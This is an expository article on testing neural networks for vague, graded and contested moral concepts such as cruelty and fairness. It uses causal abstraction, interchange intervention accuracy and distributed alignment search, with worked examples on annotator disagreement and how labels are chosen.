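# Testing Neural Networks for Vague, Graded and Contested Moral Concepts

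## How networks are tested for a concept, and why moral concepts are hard to test

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network uses a concept that people understand to reach its answers. A researcher represents the concept as a variable in a small causal model, picks a part of the network's internal state that may stand for that variable, and changes both. If the network's output changes as the causal model predicts over many trials, the researcher has evidence that the network computes with the concept. The framework belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks. The framework's standard test tasks involve logic, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

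Moral concepts such as cruelty or fairness are an obvious next target for these tests. A language model that answers "yes" when asked whether an act is cruel may compute something close to cruelty, or it may react to a word like "torture", and the answer alone does not show which. To test for the concept, researchers must first write it down in a form that gives every input a definite value. This is hard for cruelty because competent speakers hesitate over whether some acts are cruel and disagree about others. The philosophers who worked on concepts of this kind mostly did not write about neural networks, so applying their distinctions to network tests goes beyond what they claimed.

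### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that sets the variable's value from the values of other variables. For example, a model that adds three numbers x, y and z might have a variable S1 that holds x + y, a variable w that holds a copy of z, and an output S2 that is S1 + w. If x = 1, y = 3 and z = 5, then S1 = 4 and w = 5, so S2 = 9.

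An intervention overrides a mechanism. For example, we can fix S1 at 9 regardless of x and y, and leave the other rules unchanged. On the same input, the output is then 9 + 5 = 14. Interventions matter because two models can give the same output on every ordinary input and still work differently. A model that adds y and z first, and then x, always gives the right sum, but it has no S1 to fix.

A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are the real-valued activations of its units, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and nonlinear functions that lead from one layer to the next. An experimenter can therefore intervene on a network by overwriting activations during a run. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this with an imaginary brain science that could record and alter every neuron at will. They argue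 that such a science would still lack explanations, because a good explanation of thought is usually at a higher level than single cells. Researchers who study neural networks already have that kind of access, but they lack a translation from thousands of activations into a few variables that a person can understand.

A high-level causal model is a small model whose variables are human concepts. An alignment map is a function from the network's states to the model's states that specifies which part of the network's state stands for which variable. On this account, a network implements the model's computation if, under some alignment map, interventions on the network and the model have matching effects.

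Requiring matching effects is stricter than requiring that the concept be readable from the network's state. To check whether a concept is readable, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), a successful probe establishes that the property is present, but whether the network uses it is a separate, causal question. For example, a network could carry a clearly readable trace of cruelty that has no influence on its outputs.

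### Interchange interventions and their score

Writing an arbitrary number into a network may push it into a state that no input would produce. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the new value from the network's run on another input. The input being run is called the base, and the input that supplies the new value is called the source. Stanford AI Lab illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The model with S1 and w is a hypothesis about how this network works. The base is 1, 3, 5 and the source is 4, 5, 6.

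1. Run the high-level model on the source and note the value of S1, which is 9.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, but put this 9 in the place of S1 = 4. The output is 14.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activation at the place where S1 may sit, say a hidden unit L3.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite L3 with the recorded activation, and let the remaining layers finish. Compare the output with 14.

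An output of 14 supports the hypothesis that L3 carries S1. An output of 9, the base's own sum, would suggest that L3 plays no part here. An output of 15, the source's full sum, would suggest that the swap moved the third number as well as the first two.

A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs and report the share of successes. This share is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Let D be the set of base-source pairs, and write N(b←s) for the network's output on base b after the swap from source s, and H(b←s) for the high-level model's output after the corresponding swap. Then

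$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b \leftarrow s) = H(b \leftarrow s)\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. With different inputs the score can fall well below accuracy, because a network may give every right answer by a route that the high-level model does not describe. IIA is also one member of a wider family of measures of approximate fit, some of which give credit for near misses.

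Muratore and Mathis point out that the formula compares only outputs. It uses the answer that the high-level model gives after a swap, but not the model's variables or mechanisms. Yet they observe that in current practice the investigator has to commit to a complete algorithm before studying the network, because the expected answers come from running that algorithm. This is a minor inconvenience when testing for addition, but when testing for cruelty, somebody must decide what the word requires before the first experiment, and every expected answer then depends on that decision.

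### Finding the place: distributed alignment search

The addition network has a handful of units, so an experimenter could test them one by one. Real networks have far too many units for that, and a concept can lie along a direction that spans many units rather than in a single one.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q" for two input bits. Its two hidden units hold the bits after a rotation by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing the base value of p with the source value gives the high-level model p = 1 and q = 1, so it predicts "true". The corresponding swap in the network sets the first hidden unit to its source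 value, about 0.60, and leaves the second at its base value, about 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the swap fails, even though the network solves the task perfectly. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives two axes that hold exactly p and q, and a swap along the first axis produces "true", as it should.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. The procedure takes a hidden state, multiplies it by a rotation matrix, exchanges a few of the rotated coordinates between source and base, and rotates back. In symbols, if P is the projection onto the chosen subspace and I is the identity matrix, the new hidden state is

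$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = P\,h_s + (I - P)\,h_b$$

so the base keeps everything outside the subspace. The network then finishes its run, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs agree as often as possible with those of the high-level model. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. The experimenter still chooses the layer and the number of dimensions. For a yes-or-no variable one dimension may be enough: the experiments of *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) concern binary variables and exchange a single direction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the learned object in the general case as a low-rank orthogonal matrix, which picks out just the directions to exchange and leaves the rest of the rotation unspecified.

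In one experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the two equality relations, while the best search over groups of whole units reached 60%. A second experiment used BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. DAS again reached an IIA of 100%, for a variable that records whether one word entails the other ("taxi" entails "car"). But when Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, it split almost completely into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. A subspace can therefore get a perfect score even if it encodes only the information needed to compute a concept, rather than the concept itself.

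DAS was also run on networks with random weights, which perform at chance (50%) on the equality task. IIA stayed near 50% for small random networks but rose when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because the search then had many more random mechanisms to choose from. These results suggest comparing a network's IIA with the score the same search reaches on a random network. Both mathematical proof and experiments can help establish how high the score can go when the alignment map is unrestricted.

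### The variables of the benchmarks have exact definitions

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Half of it tests whether methods can locate given variables in language models. For multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the right option, a number from 1 to 4. For two-digit addition, it is the carried 1. The ones digits carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 42 to 32. For questions about cities, the variables are the country, the continent and the language.

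These variables can be hard to find even though they are exactly defined. With DAS at the best layer, the position variable scored between 91% and 100% in the three models tested. The carry variable scored 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B, which is no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether these models lack a carry variable or represent it in a form that a linear method cannot detect. They also warn that the concepts a language model uses may be unrelated to those a person uses for the same task. But because the definition of the carry is undisputed, a low score must be due to the network or the method.

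Two parts of the design require knowing the right answer to each question. The multiple-choice model uses a lookup table that lists the position of the right option for each question, and anyone who reads the question can fill it in. The benchmark also keeps only the examples that the language model answered correctly before testing. A researcher who uses the same design for cruelty has to fill in a row of the table for each act, including acts that people disagree about, and has to know which of the model's answers are wrong to discard those examples.

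The benchmark also has a technique worth borrowing for telling whether a swap moves the position of the right option or the finished answer. Its pairs often change both the position of the right option and the letters that label the options. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base labels its four options X, C, P and A, with the right one second, and the source labels them K, B, Q and D, with the right one fourth. If the swap moves the position, the network should answer A, the base's fourth label. If the swap moves the finished answer, the network should answer D. If both questions had used the same letters in the same order, the two hypotheses would have predicted the same output.

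### Five kinds of trouble with moral concepts

People use "fuzzy" and "subjective" to describe at least five different properties of moral concepts, and each property requires a different change to a test.

A concept is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply even when the relevant facts are known. One joke about a friend's haircut is not cruel and a year of daily mockery is, but for some amounts in between, a sensible speaker who knew every word that was said would not want to answer either way. A variable with only the values 0 and 1 cannot represent such a case, so whoever assigns the values has to choose one or the other.

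A graded concept comes in degrees. For example, burning an animal for an hour is crueller than burning it for a second. Graded concepts often have borderline cases, but some don't. A split of money between two people can be more or less unequal, from 51:49 to 100:0, but no split is a borderline case of inequality, because any difference makes it unequal. A concept can also have borderline cases without being graded. A mumbled "sure" may be a borderline case of a promise, although few people would say that one promise is more of a promise than another.

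The philosopher W. B. Gallie called an evaluative concept essentially contested when its users dispute its proper use without end, each side having reasons. Fairness is a good candidate. If two people earn 100 euros together, one by working six hours and the other by working four, some will call an equal split fair and others will want to divide the money by hours worked. Both sides understand the word, but they hold different conceptions of fairness, which are rival accounts of what the shared concept requires.

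Thick concepts both describe and evaluate. Calling a guard cruel describes suffering and his part in it, and also condemns him, whereas calling him a bad man only condemns him. A network might represent the description and the evaluation in different places, or might lack one of them. If a test intervenes on "cruel" and the output changes, the intervention may have acted on the network's representation of the suffering, of the condemnation, or of some mix of the two.

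A cluster concept applies when enough features on a list are present, though none is necessary. Bullying may be one, with features such as repetition, a difference in power, the wish to hurt, an audience and lasting distress. Most cases have several of these features, but any one of them can be absent. Changing "bullying" from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't specify which features have changed. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat "computational model" similarly, as a prototype concept with paradigm cases but no sharp boundaries or defining conditions, and still use it in their work.

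The money example shows that these problems can occur independently. Everyone can tell which of two splits between two people is more unequal, so inequality is graded but uncontested. The two people disagree about which split is fair, but each has an exact answer, 50:50 for one and 60:40 for the other. A finer scale fixes a variable for inequality, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about fairness, because neither person accepts 55:45 as fair.

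### Four acts, two conceptions

Cruelty plausibly has all five properties, but it is easier to study the problem each one causes in an example where the others are absent. Let the variable C stand for "cruel", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose ten annotators judge four acts. Five hold the intent conception, on which an act is cruel if the agent means somebody to suffer. The other five hold the outcome conception, on which an act is cruel if somebody does suffer from it. Each annotator applies their conception consistently.

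| Act | C, intent conception | C, outcome conception | Annotators answering "cruel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Torturing a cat for fun | 1 | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 2. Keeping hens in battery cages while wishing them well | 0 | 1 | 5 of 10 |
| 3. A taunt meant to wound that its target never hears | 1 | 0 | 5 of 10 |
| 4. Watering a neighbour's plants | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The acts cover all four combinations of intended and actual suffering. None is a borderline case for either party, so the example is contested but sharp on each side. The last column does not show this, because ten annotators who all found the hens a borderline case and tossed a coin to answer could produce the same 5 of 10.

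The high-level causal model has two inputs, the act and the wording of the question, which is either "Is this cruel?" or "Is this free of cruelty?". The act determines the value of C according to one of the two conceptions. The output is "yes" if C = 1 and the question is "Is this cruel?", or if C = 0 and the question is "Is this free of cruelty?". Otherwise it is "no". In an interchange intervention, the value of C comes from the source input and the wording comes from the base input.

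The test needs the second wording to distinguish a part of the network that carries C from one that merely stores the finished answer just before output. If every question were "Is this cruel?", C = 1 would always go with "yes" and C = 0 with "no", so the part storing the answer would pass every swap that a part carrying C would pass, however many pairs were tested. For example, the base could be the watering of the plants with the question "Is this free of cruelty?", and the source could be the torture of the cat with the question "Is this cruel?". The unaltered network answers "yes" to both. Swapping in C from the source gives the base run C = 1 under the question "Is this free of cruelty?", so its answer should change to "no". If the swap moves the stored answer instead, "yes" replaces "yes" and the answer stays the same.

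Only pairs whose base and source differ in wording can distinguish the two. A part that stores the answer matches the prediction on every pair with the same wording and on no pair with different wordings, so it scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of each. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used the same design in their experiment on word pairs, where the high-level model contains a negation variable that reverses the answer given by the entailment variable. Applying this design to cruelty assumes that "free of cruelty" is the exact opposite of "cruel". Both conceptions in the example satisfy this assumption, but a speaker faced with a borderline act might refuse both descriptions.

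Varying the question rules out one rival explanation but not others. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) consider a network component that changes the answer to a moral prompt when it is replaced. Such a component might be specific to morality, it might serve every kind of norm that people apply to behaviour, or it might only be picking up the word "morally". Prompts of a single kind cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the researchers wrote short pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard, in another standard such as etiquette or prudence, or in a descriptive quality. They kept 227 pairs based on ratings by five annotators and tested 14 open-weight models on them, with and without the word "morally". They used activation patching of attention heads, the units that carry information between words, rather than DAS.

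In each model, Liga and colleagues tested the ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral. These heads mattered for moral verdicts, since removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in a separate benchmark by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. But they were not specific to morality, because they carried about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about manners, prudence, taste or evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The models also held information about which standard was at stake, but removing it weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models in which the researchers tried this.

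A subspace that passes every swap among the four acts might represent "bad conduct" in general rather than cruelty, because every bad act among them is also cruel. A serious test would add acts that are bad but not cruel, such as skipping a safety check to save time or talking through a friend's speech.

Suppose a network follows the intent conception perfectly, one subspace carries its value of C, and swapping that subspace changes C and nothing else. A researcher who holds the outcome conception writes it into the high-level model and computes the IIA. Four acts as bases and four as sources give 16 pairs for any given choice of wording. The number of pairs on which the network and the model agree is the same for every wording, because reversing a question reverses both the network's answer and the model's prediction.

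In one pair, the base is the watering of the plants with the question "Is this cruel?", and the source is the hens. The network has C = 0 for the hens, so it answers "no" after the swap. The outcome model has C = 1 for the hens and predicts "yes", so the pair fails. All four pairs with the hens as source fail for this reason. The four pairs with the taunt as source also fail, because the network has C = 1 for the taunt and the outcome model has C = 0. The two conceptions agree on the cat and the plants, so all eight pairs with those sources succeed. The outcome model therefore gets an IIA of 8 out of 16, or 50%, while the intent model gets 16 out of 16.

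The network with the rival conception scores only 50 per cent, even though it does exactly what half of the annotators do. A subspace that does nothing gets the same score. If the swap had no effect, the network would go on answering for the base act, and for each source its answers would happen to match the outcome model's predictions on two of the four bases, which again makes 8 out of 16. The two cases differ in their scores for the separate sources. The network with the rival conception gets 4, 0, 0 and 4 matches out of 4, while the inactive subspace gets 2 every time. Researchers therefore need to report IIA for each source act, not just the average, to distinguish a rival conception from an inactive subspace.

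The 50% also depends on the choice of acts. If all sources are equally frequent, the outcome model's IIA on this network is one minus the share of acts on which the two conceptions differ, which here is a half. If the two conceptions differed only on the hens and the taunt in a test set of 100 acts, the outcome model would score 98% on a network that always follows the intent conception.

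## A yes-or-no variable, tested on agreed cases

In the example of the four acts, the outcome model lost half of its matches on the hens and the taunt, the two acts that the annotators disagree about. A researcher can keep the two-valued variable C and avoid this loss by leaving such acts out. C is then 1 for acts that nearly everyone considers cruel and 0 for acts that hardly anyone does, and the researcher makes no claim about the rest.

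The best reason for doing this is that it makes the hypothesis falsifiable. For every base, source and wording, a two-valued C gives exactly one expected answer, and any other answer counts against the model. After a failed swap, nobody can defend the model by saying that the act was only somewhat cruel. Definite predictions also take advantage of the exact access experimenters have to neural networks. Geiger and colleagues argue that because experimenters can measure and change every unit exactly, which is impossible with brains or economies, they can hold claims about these networks to a very strict standard of refutation.

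The labels are also easy to defend. Torturing a cat for fun is cruel on the intent conception, the outcome conception and almost any other a competent speaker might hold. If a supposed cruelty subspace fails on that act, a different conception of cruelty does not explain the failure.

A concept with borderline cases does not seem to have just two values, though some philosophers think it does. A researcher who disagrees with them can still stipulate a boundary.

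### Epistemicism and stipulated boundaries

Epistemicism is the view that a vague word has a sharp boundary and that nobody can know where it lies. Williamson, its best-known defender, holds that classical logic still applies to vague statements, that each one is either true or false, and that borderline cases are those where we cannot find out which. If he is right, a campaign of daily mockery becomes cruel on one particular day, though nobody could know which day it is.

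One argument for this starts from the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Let Cₙ mean that n days of mockery are cruel. One day is not cruel, and it seems that one more day never makes the difference, so if n days are not cruel, n + 1 days are not cruel either. But 364 applications of this step lead to the conclusion that a year of mockery is not cruel, which is false. According to *Knowledge and Vagueness*, epistemicists therefore reject the step, and in classical logic rejecting it amounts to accepting a sharp boundary:

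$$\neg\forall n\,(\neg C_n \rightarrow \neg C_{n+1}) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \exists n\,(\neg C_n \wedge C_{n+1})$$

The same reasoning about human ancestry implies that there was a first human being, and incredulous anthropologists answer that nature draws no such line.

*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) discusses another of Williamson's arguments, against the view that borderline sentences are neither true nor false. "That is red" is true exactly if the thing is red, so if the sentence is not true, the thing is not red. And if "That is not red" is not true either, it is not the case that the thing is not red. These two results contradict each other.

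Wright agrees that borderline cases are not gaps between truth and falsity, but he rejects epistemicism. According to the abstract of *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, he objects that Williamson's account of our ignorance explains too little, because it gives no plausible explanation of ignorance throughout a whole borderline area, or of deliberate approximations such as "roughly six feet tall". Wright proposes that two people can disagree about a borderline case without either being at fault, but if they disagree about a definite case, at least one must have fallen short in some way, for instance by overlooking something. Wright was not writing about networks, but his distinction gives a reason to test them on agreed cases that does not depend on hidden boundaries. Agreed cases are good candidates for definite cases, where a network that gives the opposite answer has made a mistake.

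For a network test, whether the boundary exists matters less than whether anyone can find it. Vecsey, another critic of Williamson, emphasises that on this theory the boundary is unknowable in principle, so more information about the case would not help. Epistemicism would justify giving C two values, but it does not help a researcher choose between them for 100 days of mockery. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, where they modelled words like "recently" using Williamson's theory. Since the boundaries were unknown, they fitted probability curves to 16,800 ratings by English speakers. These curves show how readily people apply a word after a given time, but not necessarily where a hidden boundary lies.

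A more modest defence is stipulation, where the researcher declares that, for the experiment, 30 days of mockery or more count as cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case, a speaker who uses "child" for anyone under eighteen. She cannot change the word's literal meaning, but listeners will understand that she is taking a liberty for a special purpose, so she does not have to defend the exact cut-off. However, the test is then about the researcher's own concept. A low score would not show that the network lacks a concept of cruelty, because the network's boundary might be at 20 days.

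If the test includes only agreed cases, the exact boundary hardly matters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates "tall" with a threshold for men that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so about 95% of thresholds lie between 170 and 190 cm. If a test includes only men shorter than 170 cm or taller than 190 cm, every threshold in that range produces the same labels.

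The researcher still has to draw a line between agreed and disputed cases, and that line is no sharper than the concept's own boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, so a buffer zone between true and false only moves the problem to the edges of the zone. But a mistake there matters less for a test, because it adds or removes a doubtful act without changing the labels of the clear ones.

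### When many values can become two

A two-valued variable also simplifies the network's own state, which may contain many finer values. In the theory of causal abstraction, replacing a variable's values with fewer, coarser ones is called a value merge. Geiger and colleagues explain its purpose with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Crimson and scarlet have the same effect on the bird, so a model of its behaviour can merge them into "red".

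A merge goes wrong if it joins values with different effects. Suppose that X is 0 or 1 and that Y is X + 2. If we merge both values of X into one, X no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3. In the simplest case, where the merged variable affects only the output, we can write the requirement as follows. Let f(x, u) be the output when the variable has the value x and everything else has the setting u, and let δ be the function that assigns each old value its new one. Then the merge needs

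$$\delta(x)=\delta(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(x,u)=f(x',u)\quad\text{for every } u$$

A failure of this condition is easy to miss, because the merged model may give the right answer on every ordinary input. This happens in one example that Geiger and colleagues offer as a successful merge. A network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit holds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or 0 if it does not, and another does the same with the numbers swapped. The output is half the sum of x₁, x₂ and the values of the two units. Geiger and colleagues merge the two units' values into a single bit that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and the merged model outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0. Without interventions, both models always output the larger number.

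The network and the merged model can give different outputs under an interchange intervention. Let the base be (1, 2) and the source (8, 3). In the network, the source sets the two hidden units to 5 and 0, so the output is (5 + 0 + 1 + 2)/2 = 4. In the merged model, the source sets the bit to 1, so the output is x₁ = 1. If the source were (4, 3), the bit would still be 1 and the merged model would still output 1, but the network would output 2. The network's output depends on how far apart the source's two numbers are, which the bit does not record.

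The same can happen with cruelty. A network might represent cruelty on a scale from 0 to 10 and answer "yes" to "Is this cruel?" when the score is above 5. If a test asks only this question and its reverse, scores of 6 and 9 have the same effect, so merging them into C = 1 is legitimate. If the test also asks "Does this deserve severe punishment?" and the network answers "yes" only above 8, the merge fails because 6 and 9 now lead to different answers. Whether two values are enough therefore depends on the questions in the test as well as on the concept. The merge can also fail when a single value covers cases with different features, such as two acts of bullying that have little in common.

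### Agreed pairs in practice

The study of moral attention heads by Liga and colleagues uses agreed cases. One moral pair is "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". A pair about prudence contrasts inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it, which is unwise but hardly immoral. The two versions in each pair differ by one to three words or pieces of words, and the moral pairs use the same sentence templates as the pairs about other norms.

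Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing that the pairs fell into categories. For each pair, they chose the better version and rated how much worse the other one was. They also indicated whether anyone's conduct was judged in the pair and, if so, by which standards. Liga and colleagues had decided beforehand to keep a pair only if it met three conditions. At least four annotators had to choose the intended better version, at least four had to identify the intended class of standard (moral, some other norm or none), and the median rating for moral relevance had to be high for moral pairs and low for the rest. Of the 227 pairs that met these conditions, 80 were moral, 107 concerned other norms and 40 were purely descriptive.

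All 15 rejected pairs failed because too few annotators saw the intended class of standard, usually because a second standard seemed equally relevant. No pair was rejected because annotators disagreed about which version was better. Their agreement on that question was almost perfect, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.977, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When they rated how much worse the other version was, alpha was only 0.335. This supports using a coarse variable, since annotators agreed much less about the size of a difference than about its direction. However, Liga and colleagues wrote the pairs to be clear, so the near-perfect agreement does not show how often people dispute moral cases in general. The annotators also compared two versions instead of judging one act by itself, and people can agree that mocking a crying child is worse than comforting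 one without agreeing on where cruelty begins.

Liga and colleagues filtered some additional pairs with language models, which are cheaper than human annotators. They first compared three models with the annotators on the original 242 pairs. Where at least four annotators agreed on the class of standard, the models gave the same class in 224 to 228 of 228 pairs. But as a group, the models would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the annotators' ratings excluded, so they missed most of the doubtful cases the filter was meant to remove.

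In the main experiment, Liga and colleagues ran a model on the worse version of a pair and replaced one attention head's output with that head's output from the better version. They measured how far this moved the answer towards positive words such as "acceptable", then divided each head's effect by the total for all heads. The ten supposedly moral heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The 97.5% confidence interval for the ratio of the two shares was 0.92 to 1.07 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.84 to 0.96 without it.

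Liga and colleagues decided in advance that an interval entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 would mean no meaningful specificity, and that one entirely above 1.5 would mean a strong preference for moral pairs. The test could therefore have supported the hypothesis of specifically moral heads, but the hypothesis failed for these heads. The ratio also stayed between 0.86 and 1.12 when they varied the analysis, including when they kept only pairs with unanimous ratings or put all the rejected pairs back, so the exact line between agreed and disputed pairs made little difference in this study.

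To check that the result did not depend on their own phrases, Liga and colleagues also tested the models without the ten heads on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark with labels for acceptable and unacceptable conduct. In 10 to 13 of the 14 models, depending on the prompt, removing the ten heads weakened the verdicts more than removing any of 20 random sets of heads. These scenarios are also clear-cut. In one, the narrator trains a dog to shake hands, and in another, the narrator smothers a crying baby. When the models had to choose between two versions labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any random set in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and in 7 on pairs about other norms. The evidence is therefore strongest for judgments that a model expresses in words like "good" and "wrong".

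Liga and colleagues copied and removed components, but they did not fully test a high-level causal model. They did not write down a model that predicts the answer after each swap, so they could not compute IIA. Their source and base also came from the same pair, so a head that shifts the answer may carry either the action ("comforting" instead of "mocking") or the verdict ("good" instead of "bad"). To test a two-valued variable, a researcher would take the source from an unrelated pair, such as one about returning a lost wallet, and predict that the verdict on mocking the child changes from bad to good. Removing the ten heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 23% with the word "morally" and 18% without it, so these heads are unlikely to carry the whole verdict. Liga and colleagues say they cannot yet tell exactly what a head computes.

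### The four acts after filtering

Removing the hens and the taunt leaves the torture of the cat and the watering of the plants. Two bases and two sources give four pairs for any choice of wording. The intent and outcome conceptions both assign C = 1 to the cat and C = 0 to the plants, so they predict the same answer on all four pairs. If the network follows either conception perfectly, both models get an IIA of 100%. With a subspace that has no effect on the answer, the output matches the prediction only when base and source are the same act, which gives 50%. The filtered test can therefore still detect a subspace that does not carry C.

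So filtering does not commit the researcher to either conception, but for the same reason the researcher cannot tell from the test which one the network has. There are 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four acts, and four of them match the agreed labels for the cat and the plants. These are the intent conception, the outcome conception, one that requires both intended and actual suffering, and one that requires at least one of them, and all four score 100%. In general, leaving out m acts leaves 2ᵐ assignments that the test cannot distinguish. In the set of 100 acts where the conceptions differ on only two, filtering raises the outcome model's score on an intent network from 98% to 100%. The higher score looks like better evidence for the outcome model, although the network is the same and the test has only dropped the two acts that counted against the model.

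Small panels can also let disputed acts through. If the population divides evenly over the hens and a researcher asks five people at random, the probability that at least four agree, on either side, is 12/32, or 37.5%. The hens would then enter the test as an agreed case, with a label that depends on who was asked. If the researcher asks ten people and requires eight to agree, the probability falls to about 11%. If the panel is lopsided, with nine of ten annotators holding the intent conception, the hens pass the filter as "not cruel", which lowers the outcome conception's score. Agreement among annotators shows that a case is undisputed only if the panel includes people who would be likely to disagree about it.

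### Majority labels

Many datasets keep disputed cases and label them with the majority answer. The hens and the taunt would get no label this way, because the ten annotators split five to five. An eleventh annotator would break the tie, and that person's answers would decide which network appears to lack the concept. If the annotator held the intent conception, the majority labels would match that conception on all four acts, and a network that follows the outcome conception would score 50%. If the annotator held the outcome conception, the network with the intent conception would score 50% instead.

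Majority labels can even match a conception that almost nobody holds. Suppose four of nine annotators hold the intent conception, four hold the outcome conception, and one considers an act cruel only if someone intends the suffering and it occurs.

| Act | Intent (4 people) | Outcome (4 people) | Both required (1 person) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Torturing a cat for fun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (9 of 9) |
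| 2. Keeping hens in battery cages | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (5 of 9) |
| 3. A taunt its target never hears | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (5 of 9) |
| 4. Watering a neighbour's plants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (9 of 9) |

The majority labels match the single annotator's view on every act. A network with either popular conception gets an IIA of 75%, while one with the single annotator's view gets 100%. The outvoted annotators may have made mistakes or may hold a different view, but a researcher who uses majority labels treats them as mistaken either way. If the researcher leaves the two acts out, all three networks score 100%.

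### Building on the agreed core

Defenders of agreed cases can accept that their test does not distinguish the conceptions, since it is meant only to check for the core they share. A subspace that fails on the cat and the plants represents none of these conceptions, so researchers can discard it before anyone argues about hens. If a subspace passes, researchers can go on to test it on the disputed acts.

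This is a good reply, but the same subspace may not work for the disputed acts. Suppose that a network stores intended suffering along one direction and actual suffering along another, at right angles to it, and that only intended suffering affects its answer. On every act where the intent and outcome conceptions agree, both kinds of suffering are present or both are absent. A swap along the direction halfway between the two therefore changes both together and passes every agreed test, however many agreed acts are added. Now let the source be the hens, with intended suffering at 0 and actual suffering at 1, and let the base be the plants, with both at 0. A swap along the halfway direction sets both to 0.5, a value that neither act produces. The answer would then depend on how the network handles an unusual input, and would be poor evidence of which conception of cruelty the network uses.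 To build on the agreed cases, the researcher has to repeat the search with the disputed acts included, which requires a high-level model that assigns them a value.

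## A variable with degrees, several values or probabilities

The value for the hens and the taunt could be a number between 0 and 1, a third value such as "unclear", or a probability.

The case for a richer variable is strongest when a concept comes in degrees. Suppose a teacher punishes a child by making her stand in a corner for n minutes, where n ranges from 0 to 120. A two-valued variable with its boundary at 60 gives one hour and two hours the same value, although two hours is clearly crueller. It also gives 59 and 60 minutes opposite values, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. Merging the durations into two values also fails if the network uses the difference between one and two hours elsewhere, for example to decide how severely to reprimand the teacher.

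The mathematician Émile Borel made a similar complaint about words like "heap" in 1907. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought that questions about whether such a word applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". He proposed smooth curves instead of a single step.

### One punishment, 121 durations

The table shows how three variables treat the series. The boundaries are arbitrary, and the degree G is simply n/120.

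| Minutes standing | Two values | Three values | Degree G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 39 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 40 | 0 | unclear | 0.333 |
| 59 | 0 | unclear | 0.492 |
| 60 | 1 | unclear | 0.500 |
| 80 | 1 | unclear | 0.667 |
| 81 | 1 | 1 | 0.675 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

A column for probabilities could contain the same numbers as the previous one. If the boundary of "cruel" is equally likely to lie at any minute from 1 to 120, the probability that n minutes are cruel is also n/120.

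The two-valued variable jumps once, between 59 and 60 minutes, while the degree variable rises by 1/120 with every minute. If the researcher puts the boundary in the wrong place, the average error is about the same with either variable. If the network's boundary lies at 70 minutes, the two-valued model is wrong by a full point for the ten sources from 60 to 69, out of 121, so the average error is about 0.08. If a network's scale starts ten minutes later than G, the error is 0.083 or less for each source, but it affects nearly all of them, and the average is again about 0.08. Whether it helps to spread the error out like this depends on the scoring. If the researcher accepts any answer within 0.1 of the prediction, the degree model passes on every source, while the two-valued model still fails on ten.

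### What each kind of value predicts after a swap

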